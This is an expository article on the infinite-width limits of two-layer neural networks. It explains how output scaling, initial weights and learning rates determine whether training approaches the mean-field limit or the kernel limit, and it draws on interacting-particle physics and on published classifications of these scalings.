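# Infinite-width limits of two-layer neural networks: neurons as interacting particles, and the 1/m and 1/sqrt(m) output scalings

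## Two-layer networks and what an infinite-width limit is

A two-layer neural network is a function that adds together the outputs of many small functions of the same form, called neurons. The number of neurons, m, is the network's width. Training adjusts the numbers inside each neuron until the sum fits a set of examples. A wide network has many of these numbers (1,010,000 with 100 input variables and 10,000 neurons), and the way each one changes depends on all the rest.

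An infinite-width limit removes most of that detail. Suppose we train networks of width m = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on for the same task, with a fixed rule for how the output scaling, random starting weights and training step size change with m. If the course of training converges as m grows, the course it converges to is the infinite-width limit under that rule. Researchers study this limit because it is easier to analyse than a network of 10,000 neurons and may be close to it.

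Different scaling rules give different limits, two of which matter here. In the mean-field limit, each neuron moves a finite distance during training, and an equation describes how the population of neurons shifts. In the kernel limit, the neurons barely move, but the network's output still changes enough to fit the data.

### The network and its training

An input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness values of an image. Neuron i has d input weights, written wᵢ. It multiplies each input number by the corresponding weight and adds the products, which gives a single number wᵢ·x. An activation function σ then bends this number. One common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Last comes multiplication by an output weight aᵢ. The whole network is

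f(x) = m^(−γ) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to m.

We write θ = (a, w) for the parameters of one neuron and φ(x; θ) = a σ(w·x) for its output before scaling. For example, a ReLU neuron with a = 3 and w = (1, −2), given the input x = (4, 1), has w·x = 2 and so outputs 6. Many networks also add a constant inside the activation. We leave it out because appending a 1 to every input has the same effect.

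The number m^(−γ) is the output factor. With γ = 1 the network takes the average of its neurons' outputs, and with γ = 1/2 it takes their sum divided by √m. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, remark that their factor 1/m is a convenience, since redefining the activation would absorb it. That is true of the formula, but in training, moving a factor from one place to another changes how far a step of a given size moves the output.

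Training needs examples, each an input x with a target y, and a measure of error. The squared loss is

L = ½ E[(y − f(x))²],

where E denotes the average over the data. The difference r = y − f(x) is the residual, the part of the target that the network still misses.

Before training, the programmer draws the parameters of every neuron independently from one distribution, for instance a Gaussian centred at zero. This is random initialization. Gradient descent then lowers the loss step by step. Each step moves every parameter in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, by an amount proportional to the slope and to a chosen constant η, the learning rate. For the squared loss, one step adds to θᵢ the quantity

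η m^(−γ) E[r ∇φ(x; θᵢ)].

Here ∇φ contains the derivatives of the neuron's output with respect to its own parameters: σ(w·x) for the output weight a, and a σ′(w·x) x for the input weights w. In practice, programmers estimate the average from one example or a small random batch at each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent.

Theorists usually replace the steps with continuous motion. If η is very small and t = ηk stands for the time after k steps, the parameters follow a smooth path with velocity

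dθᵢ/dt = m^(−γ) E[r ∇φ(x; θᵢ)].

This is gradient flow. The factor m^(−γ) slows each neuron down as the network widens, so the learning rate must grow with m for the neurons to move a non-vanishing distance in a fixed time. Mei and colleagues include this growth in their update rule.

### Averages, and sums divided by √m

Two theorems about m independent random numbers drawn from the same distribution explain why the exponents 1 and 1/2 come up rather than others. By the law of large numbers, their sum divided by m approaches the mean of the distribution as m grows. The central limit theorem concerns their deviations from that mean. If the distribution has a finite variance, the sum of these deviations divided by √m approaches a Gaussian distribution, so it stays random instead of shrinking to zero or blowing up.

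Coin flips show the difference between dividing a sum by m and dividing it by √m. Each of m fair flips counts as +1 for heads and −1 for tails. A result one standard deviation above an even split has 55 heads in 100 flips, 5,050 in 10,000, or 500,500 in a million, so the sums are 10, 100 and 1,000. Dividing these sums by m gives 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, which approach the mean of zero, while dividing by √m gives 1 each time.

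If a coin is biased so that each toss has mean 0.2, the average tends to 0.2, but the sum divided by √m is typically about 2 for m = 100, 20 for m = 10,000 and 200 for m = 1,000,000. A factor 1/√m therefore keeps the network's output finite at the start of training, as m grows, only if the neurons' contributions have mean zero. This is one reason to draw the output weights symmetrically around zero.

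Before training, the outputs φ(x; θᵢ) at a given input x are such independent numbers. With symmetric output weights, a very wide network starts as almost the zero function under a factor 1/m, and as a random function of ordinary size under a factor 1/√m. Neal (1994) worked out the second case in a report on infinitely wide networks with random weights. In his later course slides, *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, Neal (2012) keeps the variation of the function the same as m grows by shrinking the standard deviation of the output weights by a factor of √m. The values of the function at any finite set of inputs then become jointly Gaussian, which makes the random function a Gaussian process. This limit depends on finite variance. Neal's 1994 report also treats output weights from heavy-tailed distributions, for which the usual central limit theorem fails and the resulting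 functions are quite different.

Neal wanted a sensible prior distribution over functions for Bayesian inference, and his limit involves no gradient descent. Once training begins, the two theorems no longer apply as they stand because the parameters are no longer independent. Every neuron moves in response to the same residual, which depends on all the neurons.

### Interchangeable neurons

The analysis is workable because the order of the neurons has no effect on the output. Swapping the parameters of neurons 3 and 8, for example, leaves the sum unchanged. A network of 100 different neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings, all of which compute the same function. So it is enough to record which parameter values occur and how often.

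The empirical distribution does this. It places a mass of 1/m at the parameters of each neuron:

ρ̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ δ(θᵢ),

where δ(θᵢ) is a unit of mass concentrated at the point θᵢ. The output of the network is an average over this distribution, multiplied by a number that depends only on the width:

f(x) = m^(1−γ) ∫ φ(x; θ) ρ̂(dθ).

Given m and γ, nothing else about the neurons enters. The same holds for the loss. With γ = 1, Mei and colleagues expand the square and find three kinds of term. In the normalization used here,

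L = ½ E[y²] + (1/m) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/2m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ),

with V(θ) = −E[y φ(x; θ)] and U(θ, θ′) = E[φ(x; θ) φ(x; θ′)]. The term V is low for a neuron whose output tends to agree with the target. The term U is high for two neurons whose outputs agree with each other, so the loss penalizes duplicated effort. Both sums are averages over the empirical distribution.

Under gradient flow, a neuron's velocity depends on its position and on the residual, and the residual depends on the neurons only through ρ̂. Two neurons at the same point would therefore always move together. The empirical distribution at one time determines it at all later times, regardless of how the neurons are labeled.

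For large m, the cloud of m points resembles a smooth distribution, the neuron density ρ. If the data have a symmetry, ρ can share it even where no finite cloud of points could. Mei and colleagues use this in an example where neither the data nor the starting weights have a preferred direction. The symmetry reduces a problem with many weights per neuron to one about only the length of the weight vector.

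### The gas behind the analogy

Physicists met the same problem in the nineteenth century. Chaintron and Diez (2022) recount in *Propagation of chaos* that Boltzmann thought it hopeless and unnecessary to follow each particle of a gas, and looked instead for an equation for the distribution of a typical particle. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is the simplest example of this kind of thinking. It relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas through a constant R, without referring to individual molecules.

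Strictly, such a law holds only for an infinite system. In the thermodynamic limit, the number of particles and the volume both go to infinity while their ratio stays fixed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses the ideal gas to illustrate how a law derived for infinitely many particles can be accurate for a finite number. A litre of air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and the number in its left half typically differs from an even split by less than one part in 10¹¹. If molecules were added at fixed temperature without enlarging the volume, the pressure would grow without bound. A network has no volume to enlarge, so keeping its limit finite depends on choosing how the output factor, the initial weights and the learning rate scale with width.

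A network has far fewer neurons than a gas has molecules, so its relative fluctuations are larger. They are about 1/√m for m neurons, which is 1% for 10,000 neurons and 10% for 100. In *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018) treat the parameters as particles and the loss as the potential that governs their interaction. They derive a law of large numbers and a central limit theorem for the empirical distribution during training, with fluctuations of order m^(−1/2). Their derivation is a formal calculation in the physicist's style, not a full proof.

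Neurons in a network interact, unlike the molecules of an ideal gas, so the theory that fits them is the one for interacting particles. Kac gave the first rigorous treatment of a simplified gas with random collisions, and in 1966 McKean extended the idea to particles that diffuse and influence one another. *Topics in propagation of chaos* (Sznitman, 1991) is the standard set of lectures on the subject. Interaction makes two initially independent particles dependent in a finite system, but in an infinite system they evolve independently, each following the same distribution (Guerin, 2026). This central phenomenon is called propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means statistical independence. Because of it, the law of large numbers still applies after training has begun.

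| Network | Gas |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Particle |
| Parameters θ = (a, w) | Position |
| Loss | Energy |
| Neuron density ρ | Density of the gas |
| Width m | Number of particles |

The positions in this table are points in the (d + 1)-dimensional parameter space, not places in the network. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) gives a longer dictionary of this kind, in which having far more parameters than the data require corresponds to the thermodynamic limit. The dictionary is useful, but the analogy fails in several ways.

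Under gradient flow, neurons have no inertia. A force on a gas particle changes its velocity, and a particle with no force on it keeps moving. In gradient flow the slope of the loss sets the velocity itself, so a neuron stops as soon as the slope at its position is zero. It moves like a bead sinking through syrup. Gradient flow also never increases the loss, whereas an isolated gas conserves its energy. Some training methods add momentum, and *Global Convergence of Second-order Dynamics in Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) studies them in the same way, by passing from moving particles to a moving distribution.

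Neurons also interact only through the data. Their interaction U(θ, θ′) is an average over examples, so the forces between them change when the data change. Distance in parameter space does not determine the strength of the interaction. Two ReLU neurons that are never active on the same example have U = 0, however similar their weights, and the neurons (a, w) = (2, w) and (1, 2w) are at different points but compute the same function.

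In the usual mean-field approximation, as *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) explains, physicists assume that particles respond only to a field they form collectively, rather than acting on each other directly. In a two-layer network this holds exactly at any width, because the residual is such a field and neurons affect each other only through it. Letting m go to infinity removes the randomness in the field that comes from the finite sample of neurons.

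Plain gradient descent has no temperature either. In a gas, temperature measures random motion. Gradient descent on the full data has no randomness after the initial draw, so it has no noise to move the neurons out of a bad arrangement. Stochastic gradient descent is noisy, and Huang and Deng's dictionary pairs its noise with an "effective temperature". They warn against taking this literally, because the noise is stronger in some directions than in others and depends on the parameters and the data, so training need not settle into the equilibrium that an ordinary temperature would produce. A true temperature requires deliberately adding suitable random noise to each neuron's motion.

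### Two meanings of "mean-field"

The literature uses "mean-field" in both a strict and a loose sense, and confusing them leads to the wrong limit. In the strict sense, the mean-field theory of two-layer networks describes how the density of neurons evolves. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) uses the term this way and credits it to the physics tradition. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) uses "mean-field limit" only for networks whose output is multiplied by 1/m rather than 1/√m.

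In its loose sense, "mean-field" covers almost any calculation for very wide networks. *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) applies the term to untrained networks with random weights, and approximates the input to each activation function as a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance. Since the networks are not trained, no density changes over time. *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes its subject from such studies because they disregard the learning dynamics. Simon and colleagues also use the loose sense, calling the behaviour of infinitely wide networks in general "mean-field" before dividing it into a regime where features change and one where they do not.

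In a network with a factor 1/√m and initial weights whose spread does not depend on m, the neuron density does not move in the infinite-width limit, although many authors would call the analysis mean-field. Suppose that every neuron's output shifts by a small amount δ in the direction that reduces the residual. The sum changes by mδ. With a factor 1/m, the network's output changes by δ, so a visible change in the output requires a visible change in the neurons. With a factor 1/√m, the output changes by √m δ, so a shift of only 1/√m per neuron is enough. At a width of 10,000, a shift of 0.01 per neuron changes the output by 1. As m grows, the shifts vanish, the density stays where it began, and training follows a fixed kernel, a function that determines how a correction at one input affects the output at another.

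The network can be written as f(x) = (α/m) Σᵢ φ(x; θᵢ), where α is the output multiplier, so a factor of 1/√m corresponds to α = √m. According to *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020), the kernel view requires α to go to infinity with m, while the mean-field view can keep it at a constant such as 1. The output factor alone does not determine which view applies, because the size of the initial weights and the learning rates also matter. If a network has a factor of 1/√m and its output weights also start at a size of 1/√m, the two combine to 1/m and the network is an average of ordinary-sized terms. With a suitable learning rate for each layer, the density of its neurons then changes during training.

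## Choosing the output factor, the initial weights and the learning rate together

The limit depends on the initial weights and the learning rate of each layer as well as the output factor, so a factor of either 1/√m or 1/m can lead to the kernel limit or the mean-field limit. Counting powers of m is usually enough to tell which limit a network approaches.

### Counting powers of m

Take initial weights of order one, which means that their typical size does not depend on m, and draw the output weights symmetrically around zero. Let both layers have the same learning rate η. The time t = ηk used earlier hides the learning rate, so here one unit of time is a fixed number of training steps instead. A neuron then has velocity

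dθᵢ/dt = η m^(−γ) E[r ∇φ(x; θᵢ)].

The initial output is m^(−γ) times a sum of typical size √m, so it is of order m^(1/2−γ).

The learning rate follows from how fast the output changes. By the chain rule,

df(x)/dt = η m^(−2γ) Σᵢ E[r(x′) ∇φ(x; θᵢ)·∇φ(x′; θᵢ)],

where the average runs over training inputs x′. The terms of this sum do not cancel across neurons. At x′ = x, for example, the inner product is a square, which is positive for every neuron that responds to x. The sum is therefore of order m, and the output changes at a rate of order η m^(1−2γ). For the output to change by order one in unit time, η must be of order m^(2γ−1).

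With this learning rate, each neuron moves a distance of order m^(2γ−1) × m^(−γ) = m^(γ−1) in unit time. For a width of 10,000, ignoring constants, the three quantities are as follows.

| γ | Initial output, m^(1/2−γ) | Learning rate, m^(2γ−1) | Neuron movement, m^(γ−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3/4 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 |

The initial output times the neuron movement is 1/√m for every γ, or 0.01 in each row. So within this family, a very wide network cannot both start as a random function of ordinary size and move its neurons a noticeable distance. Only values of γ from 1/2 to 1 are useful, because the initial output grows with m below 1/2 and the neuron movement grows with m above 1.

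In *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*, Golikov (2020) counts powers of m more generally, with a separate learning rate for each layer. His rules for combining powers are heuristic, but the exponents they predict matched his numerical measurements. He splits the trained output into four parts, which come from the initial weights, the change in the output weights, the change in the input weights, and the product of the two changes. The last part scales as m^(−1) at γ = 1/2 and as m^(−1/2) at γ = 3/4, but stays of order one at γ = 1. With an output factor of 1/m, what one layer learns therefore depends on what the other has already learned, even at infinite width.

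### Scalings that fail

With a factor 1/m and a learning rate that does not grow with m, the output changes at a rate of order 1/m. A network of 10,000 neurons then needs about 10,000 units of time to learn what it would learn in one with a learning rate proportional to m, and the loss curve becomes flatter as the network gets wider. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, call a scaling trivial if the function stays at its initial value in the limit, as it does here when the number of steps is fixed. More steps can make up for the small learning rate. Some proofs of the mean-field limit keep the rate per step constant and let the number of steps grow in proportion to m.

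A factor 1/√m fails in a different way if the neuron outputs have a nonzero mean, because the initial output then grows like √m, as with the biased coin. With a mean of 0.5 and 10,000 neurons, it is 50, and the squared loss starts above 1,000 even if the targets are of order one. The large residual also makes the neurons move faster, and each must move about 0.5 instead of 0.01 to cancel the offset, so the argument that neurons barely move no longer applies. Output weights distributed symmetrically around zero prevent this, and pairing every neuron (a, w) with a neuron (−a, w) makes the initial output exactly zero.

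Training diverges if the learning rate is too large. For a single training example, one small step multiplies the residual by about 1 − ηK, where K = m^(−2γ) Σᵢ |∇φ(x; θᵢ)|². If K = 1, a rate of 0.5 halves the residual each step, while a rate of 3 turns a residual of 1 into −2, then 4, then −8. If the learning rate grows faster than m^(2γ−1), ηK grows without bound, so sufficiently wide networks overshoot from the first step.

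This problem arises with ordinary software settings. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) describes the "standard parameterization", the default in PyTorch, as having no explicit scaling factor. In a two-layer network, the output weights start at size 1/√m and the input weights at a size independent of m. With learning rate η, a step on the output weights changes the output by order ηm, so η has to shrink like 1/m. Yang and Hu tested this with two-hidden-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the largest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/width. At that reduced rate, the standard parameterization has a kernel limit.

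In classification, the output can sometimes diverge without harm, because only its sign determines the predicted class. *Dynamically Stable Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers* (Golikov, 2020) uses the cross-entropy loss, whose slope stays bounded however large the output becomes. The neurons can therefore evolve in a well-defined way even while the output goes to infinity. The squared loss doesn't offer this protection, because its slope grows with the error.

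### The mean-field limit with a factor 1/√m

The mean-field network is f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with weights of order one and a learning rate of order m. To write it with a factor 1/√m, define new output weights bᵢ = aᵢ/√m. Then

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ bᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

and the bᵢ start at size 1/√m. The function is unchanged, and it remains to find learning rates that also leave its training unchanged.

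In the original form, with η = m, one step adds E[r σ(wᵢ·x)] to aᵢ. Since bᵢ = aᵢ/√m, the same step must add E[r σ(wᵢ·x)]/√m to bᵢ. This equals the negative gradient of the loss with respect to bᵢ in the new form, so the learning rate for the output weights is 1. For the input weights, the original step adds aᵢ E[r σ′(wᵢ·x) x] to wᵢ. The negative gradient with respect to wᵢ in the new form is (1/√m) bᵢ E[r σ′(wᵢ·x) x], which is 1/m times that step, so the learning rate for the input weights is m. In general, multiplying a parameter by a constant c requires multiplying its learning rate by c².

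The two layers need separate learning rates. With a rate of 1 for both, the output weights move by about 1/√m, which is comparable to their initial size, but the input weights move by only 1/m. In the limit, the hidden neurons stay fixed and only the output weights train, so this is a kernel method even though the output factor and the initial output weights multiply to 1/m. A shared rate of m also fails, because the output would then change by order m in each step.

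Yang and Hu also rescale the input weights, writing wᵢ = √m uᵢ. By the c² rule, the learning rate for uᵢ is 1. All trainable weights now start at size 1/√m and share a learning rate of order 1. For a ReLU, σ(√m u·x) = √m σ(u·x), so this √m cancels the output factor 1/√m and the network becomes a plain sum. The following networks all have the same mean-field limit (sizes and rates are orders of magnitude).

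| Network | Initial output weights | Initial input weights | Rate for output weights | Rate for input weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/m) Σ a σ(w·x) | 1 | 1 | m | m |
| (1/√m) Σ b σ(w·x) | 1/√m | 1 | 1 | m |
| (1/√m) Σ b σ(√m u·x) | 1/√m | 1/√m | 1 | 1 |
| Σ b σ(u·x), ReLU only | 1/√m | 1/√m | 1 | 1 |
| Σ c σ(w·x) | 1/m | 1 | 1/m | m |

The third row is the one-hidden-layer case of Yang and Hu's maximal update parameterization (μP). They designed it for networks with any number of layers, where the standard and NTK parameterizations lead to kernel limits. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) explains that μP is "maximal" because a larger multiplier in any layer would make that layer's activations, or their changes during training, blow up as m grows. Each layer therefore learns as much as it can without becoming unstable.

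The rates in the table are for plain gradient descent. Optimizers such as Adam and RMSProp divide each slope by a running estimate of its size, so a step moves a parameter by about η regardless of the slope's size. With weights of order one, the required rate becomes m^(γ−1), which is 1 for a factor 1/m and 1/√m for a factor 1/√m. Rescaling a parameter by c multiplies its rate by c instead of c². *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends Yang and Hu's analysis to these optimizers and finds a similar division between two kinds of limit, with an "operator" limit in place of the kernel limit. In the operator limit, the output responds nonlinearly to the errors.

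### Exponents between 1/2 and 1

At γ = 3/4, a neuron in a network of 10,000 moves about 0.1, ten times as far as at γ = 1/2. This distance still goes to zero as m grows, which suggests a kernel limit. *Normalization effects on shallow neural networks and related asymptotic expansions* (Yu and Spiliopoulos, 2022) proves that the limit is a kernel limit for every γ strictly between 1/2 and 1.

Their theorem concerns stochastic gradient descent on the squared loss with a fixed, finite set of examples. It assumes a smooth, bounded activation function, which excludes the ReLU. The initial neurons are drawn independently from one distribution, with bounded, mean-zero output weights that are independent of the input weights. The learning rate is η₀ m^(2γ−2) per step, where η₀ is a constant. One unit of time is m steps, so the learning rate per unit of time is η₀ m^(2γ−1), which matches the scaling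 found above.

As m grows, the neuron density stays at its initial value and the output approaches a deterministic function F that satisfies

dF(x)/dt = η₀ E[(y − F(x′)) A(x, x′)], with F = 0 at the start.

Here A(x, x′) is the neural tangent kernel, the average of σ(w·x) σ(w·x′) + a² σ′(w·x) σ′(w·x′) x·x′ over the initial neurons. It does not change during training. The exponent γ does not appear in the equation, so γ = 0.51 and γ = 0.99 have the same limit. The equation is the same at γ = 1/2, but the output starts as a random Gaussian function instead of zero. Under a further condition on the activation and the data, F fits all the training targets as time goes to infinity.

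The exponent does affect how a finite network differs from this limit. Yu and Spiliopoulos expand the output as

f ≈ F + m^(−(1−γ)) Q₁ + m^(−2(1−γ)) Q₂ + … + m^(−(γ−1/2)) R.

The deterministic terms Q₁, Q₂ and so on arise because the neurons' small movements change the kernel, which changes how the neurons move. The random term R comes from the initial output, whose size is m^(1/2−γ). On the training examples, all these corrections decay exponentially with training time.

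The largest deterministic correction has the size of the neuron movement, and the random correction has the size of the initial output. The table for m = 10,000 shows that the two are equal at γ = 3/4. Below 3/4 the random correction is larger, so networks with different random starting weights scatter around the kernel limit. At γ = 0.6 in the table, the random correction is of order 0.4 and the largest deterministic one is of order 0.025. Above 3/4 the deterministic correction is larger, and the networks all depart from the limit in the same way. At γ = 0.9 the first three deterministic terms are of order 0.4, 0.16 and 0.06, and the random term is of order 0.025.

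Q₁ vanishes if the initial output weights are distributed symmetrically around zero, because its formula depends on them only through the averages of a and a³, which are then both zero. The leading deterministic correction is then Q₂, of size m^(−2(1−γ)), which becomes larger than the random correction when γ exceeds 5/6 rather than 3/4.

Yu and Spiliopoulos prove the expansion for γ up to 5/6 and derive it by formal induction beyond that. As γ approaches 1, the powers of m in front of the deterministic terms shrink more slowly as m grows, so more of these terms exceed the random one. At γ = 1 none of the deterministic terms is small, so the expansion around a fixed kernel fails and the moving density of the mean-field limit replaces it.

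When γ is close to 1, the kernel limit poorly describes networks of any feasible width. At γ = 0.9, neuron movement is of order m^(−0.1), which falls to 0.1 only at a width of ten billion.

Yu and Spiliopoulos call the deterministic terms a bias and conclude that, to leading order, bias and variance both decrease as width and training time increase. But at a fixed width, raising γ reduces the random term and enlarges the deterministic ones. The larger bias need not make the network less accurate, because it is the distance from the kernel limit, not from the true function. In their image-classification experiments, accuracy rose with γ.

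A companion paper, *Normalization effects on deep neural networks* (Yu and Spiliopoulos, 2022), derives a similar expansion for two hidden layers. The exponent of the outer layer matters most. The layers also need different learning rates, because with one shared rate the network does not train properly as both layers become wide.

### Classifying the possible limits

Yang and Hu's *dynamical dichotomy* theorem explains why no new kind of limit appears for γ between 1/2 and 1. They consider scalings in which the learning rate and each layer's multiplier and initial weight size are all powers of m. After discarding the scalings that blow up and those that never change the function, they compute a number s such that the last hidden layer's activations change by order m^(−s) during training. The limit has feature learning if s = 0 and is a kernel limit if s > 0. For the family in the first table,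 s = 1 − γ, so only γ = 1 gives feature learning.

Yang and Hu define a kernel limit by how the output evolves and feature learning by how the hidden activations change, so the theorem does not follow from the definitions alone. For example, a linear network that trains only its input weights satisfies both definitions. Yang and Hu prove the dichotomy for the tanh activation and for a smoothed version of the ReLU, with a number of training steps that does not grow with m. It follows that every feature-learning limit in their class starts from zero output, and that no limit in the class adds a few nonlinear corrections to kernel training. The expansion of Yu and Spiliopoulos is consistent with the second result because its corrections vanish at infinite width.

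Golikov's second paper allows the output to vanish or diverge, as long as training can still change the predicted classes. He studies networks with one hidden layer and, in his main classification of scalings, gives both layers the same learning rate m^q for weights of order one. The admissible scalings satisfy γ − 1/2 ≤ q ≤ γ. Each neuron would move an unbounded distance in one step if q were above γ, and the change in the output would be negligible compared with the initial output if q were below γ − 1/2.

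Four conditions divide the band: the initial output is finite and nonzero, the kernel multiplied by the learning rate is finite and nonzero, these two quantities are of the same order, and the kernel changes during training. Each condition holds along a straight line in the plane of γ and q. The lines cut the band into 13 pieces (three areas, seven line segments and three points), each with its own limit. The exponents that Yu and Spiliopoulos studied lie on the segment q = 2γ − 1, excluding its endpoints. The three points satisfy more of the conditions than the neighbouring pieces do.

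| Limit | γ | q | Initial output of order one | Kernel of order one | Output and kernel of same order | Kernel changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 1/2 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mean-field | 1 | 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| "Sym-default" | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes | no | no | yes |

The sym-default limit resembles ordinary practice, in which programmers widen a network without lowering its learning rate. In this limit, the network's output diverges after the first training step, and only the sign of the output remains meaningful.

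An ordinary finite network satisfies all four conditions, but no choice of γ and q does so in the limit. To address this, Golikov adds a random function to the mean-field network. The function is the output that the initial neurons would have under a factor 1/√m, and training never changes it. He compared the limits with a network of 128 neurons trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. The kernel limit followed this network for about 20 steps, and from about step 80 the ordinary mean-field limit was closer. The corrected version stayed close throughout. His derivation assumes that the two layers compute their gradients from different examples, unlike in normal training.

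Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, vary the initial weight sizes of the two layers separately and follow gradient flow to the end of training, with the same learning rate for both layers. Two exponents are enough to describe the scaling, because multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the other's by it leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged. The product of the output factor and the two initial weight sizes is of order m^(−γ), which agrees with the γ used so far when the weights are of order one. The ratio of the initial output weight size to the initial input weight size is of order m^(−γ′).

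One classification of these networks uses the largest relative change in the input weights during training. In the linear regime, this change goes to zero as m grows, and the network behaves like a kernel method. In the condensed regime, the change goes to infinity. In the critical regime, on the boundary between the two, it stays of order one. The mean-field network, at γ = 1 and γ′ = 0, is in the critical regime.

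The boundary follows from how large a function the network can represent near its starting point. If all m neurons contribute in the same direction, their total is of order m^(1−γ). For γ < 1, this total is more than enough to fit targets of order one, so the input weights hardly need to move. For γ > 1, some weights must grow. If the output weights start much smaller than the input weights, they can grow alone until the two are similar in size. This raises the total to order m^(1−γ+γ′), so the linear regime also includes networks with γ′ > γ − 1. In the remaining region, where γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1, the input weights must grow by an unbounded factor.

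Luo and colleagues proved that the relative change goes to zero on one side of the boundary and to infinity on the other. The proof for the condensed regime assumes that training reaches a small error. They also measured the change in networks of 1,000 to 40,000 neurons fitted to four points on a line, and repeated the test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The boundary appeared close to its predicted location. With γ = 1/2 and γ′ = 0, the neurons in the four-point problem stayed near their initial positions and the fitted curve was jagged. With γ = 1.75, the neurons with noticeable contributions gathered in a few directions, and the curve was nearly a set of straight segments. They left open the question of why neurons condense in this way.

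Yang and Hu's classification excludes the condensed regime. If γ > 1 and the weights start at order one, any learning rate that changes the output within a fixed number of steps also moves the neurons an unbounded distance, so Yang and Hu reject the scaling as unstable. Luo and colleagues include it because they allow unlimited training time and treat unbounded relative movement as a separate regime.

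In their diagram, the common He and LeCun schemes have γ = γ′ = 1/2 and belong to the linear regime. When the number of inputs is fixed, the Xavier scheme makes both layers' weights shrink like 1/√m, which puts it at γ = 1, γ′ = 0, the same point as the mean-field network. The name "Xavier" can mislead, because Yu and Spiliopoulos use it for the factor 1/√m with weights of order one, which has a kernel limit.

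### Work from 2025 and 2026

*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) writes the scaling rule with a separate exponent for the network's final output. The other exponents (for the layer multipliers, the initial weights and the learning rate) can be exchanged for one another, as in the table of equivalent networks. Stable feature learning requires the final exponent to be 1/2. In a two-layer network with weights of order one, the output is then divided by √m twice, once in the output layer and once at the end, for a total factor of 1/m.

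Their main result concerns predictive coding, a method from neuroscience in which neurons first adjust their activity to reduce local errors and then change their weights. For linear networks, they prove that the same scalings give stable feature learning as in ordinary gradient descent. The relative difference between the two methods' gradients is of order 1/m, so the gradients converge as the width grows. The standard parameterization blows up with width under both methods.

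*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) restates the equivalence between μP and the mean-field limit for one hidden layer, but questions the claim that the kernel limit learns no features. It argues that very small changes in many neurons have a large joint effect. These changes do add up to an order-one change in the output, but the similarity between two inputs, as measured by the hidden activations, does not change in the kernel limit. Yang and Hu conclude that a new output layer trained on these activations performs no better than one trained on the activations of the random initial network.

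Other recent work questions the assumption that only the width grows. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) first considers networks whose width goes to infinity while the input dimension, the batch size and the number of steps stay fixed. This limit describes wide image-recognition networks well on simple tasks such as CIFAR-10. According to the paper, it overestimates performance when the amount of data is large compared with the model.

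*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* lets the size of the target grow with the size of the model. The model is a sum of products of trainable numbers, trained to reproduce a large table of values (a tensor). Depending on how the target size, the number of products and the initial variance grow relative to one another, training follows a fixed kernel or one of two mean-field regimes, one with too few products for the target and the other with more than enough. If the initial weights are very large, there is a further regime of "free evolution", in which the target is negligible and training mostly shrinks the model's initial output. The kernel limit disappears if the factors in each product share the same weights.

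## Deriving the equation for the neuron density under 1/m scaling

When the output is scaled by 1/m, the initial weights are of order one and the learning rate is m, every neuron moves a noticeable distance during training, so the neuron density changes. We derive the equation for this change by adding up the motions of the individual neurons, which requires the force on each one.

### An energy for m neurons

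The squared loss consists, as before, of a constant, a one-neuron term V(θ) = −E[y φ(x; θ)] and a pair term U(θ, θ′) = E[φ(x; θ) φ(x; θ′)]. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden multiply the loss by the width to obtain a total energy,

H = mL = (m/2) E[y²] + Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/2m) Σᵢ Σⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ).

Gradient flow on L with a learning rate of m is the same as gradient flow on H with a learning rate of 1, so neuron i has velocity

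dθᵢ/dt = −∇V(θᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ ∇U(θᵢ, θⱼ),

where ∇ acts on the first argument of U. The ½ disappears because each neuron occurs in the double sum both as i and as j.

Each of the m pair forces on a neuron has a factor 1/m, so their total stays of order one. In a network of 10,000 neurons, the double sum over pairs has 10⁸ terms. If a typical term is 1, the pair energy is 10⁸/20,000 = 5,000, which is comparable to the sum of the 10,000 one-neuron terms. Without the factor 1/m, the pair energy would be 50 million, and the force on each neuron would grow with the width.

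Physicists use the same scaling for magnets in which every spin interacts equally with every other. In the simplest such model, the Curie–Weiss magnet, each of N spins is +1 or −1, and a factor 1/N in front of the pair terms makes the energy proportional to N. *Statistical mechanics and dynamics of solvable models with long-range interactions* (2009) explains that energy and entropy then grow at the same rate and can compete, which phase transitions require. One can instead leave the energy unscaled and let the temperature grow with N. The 1/N factor is called the "Kac prescription", and *Long-range systems, (non)extensivity, and the rescaling of energies* (2025) describes its use for gravity and other long-range forces.

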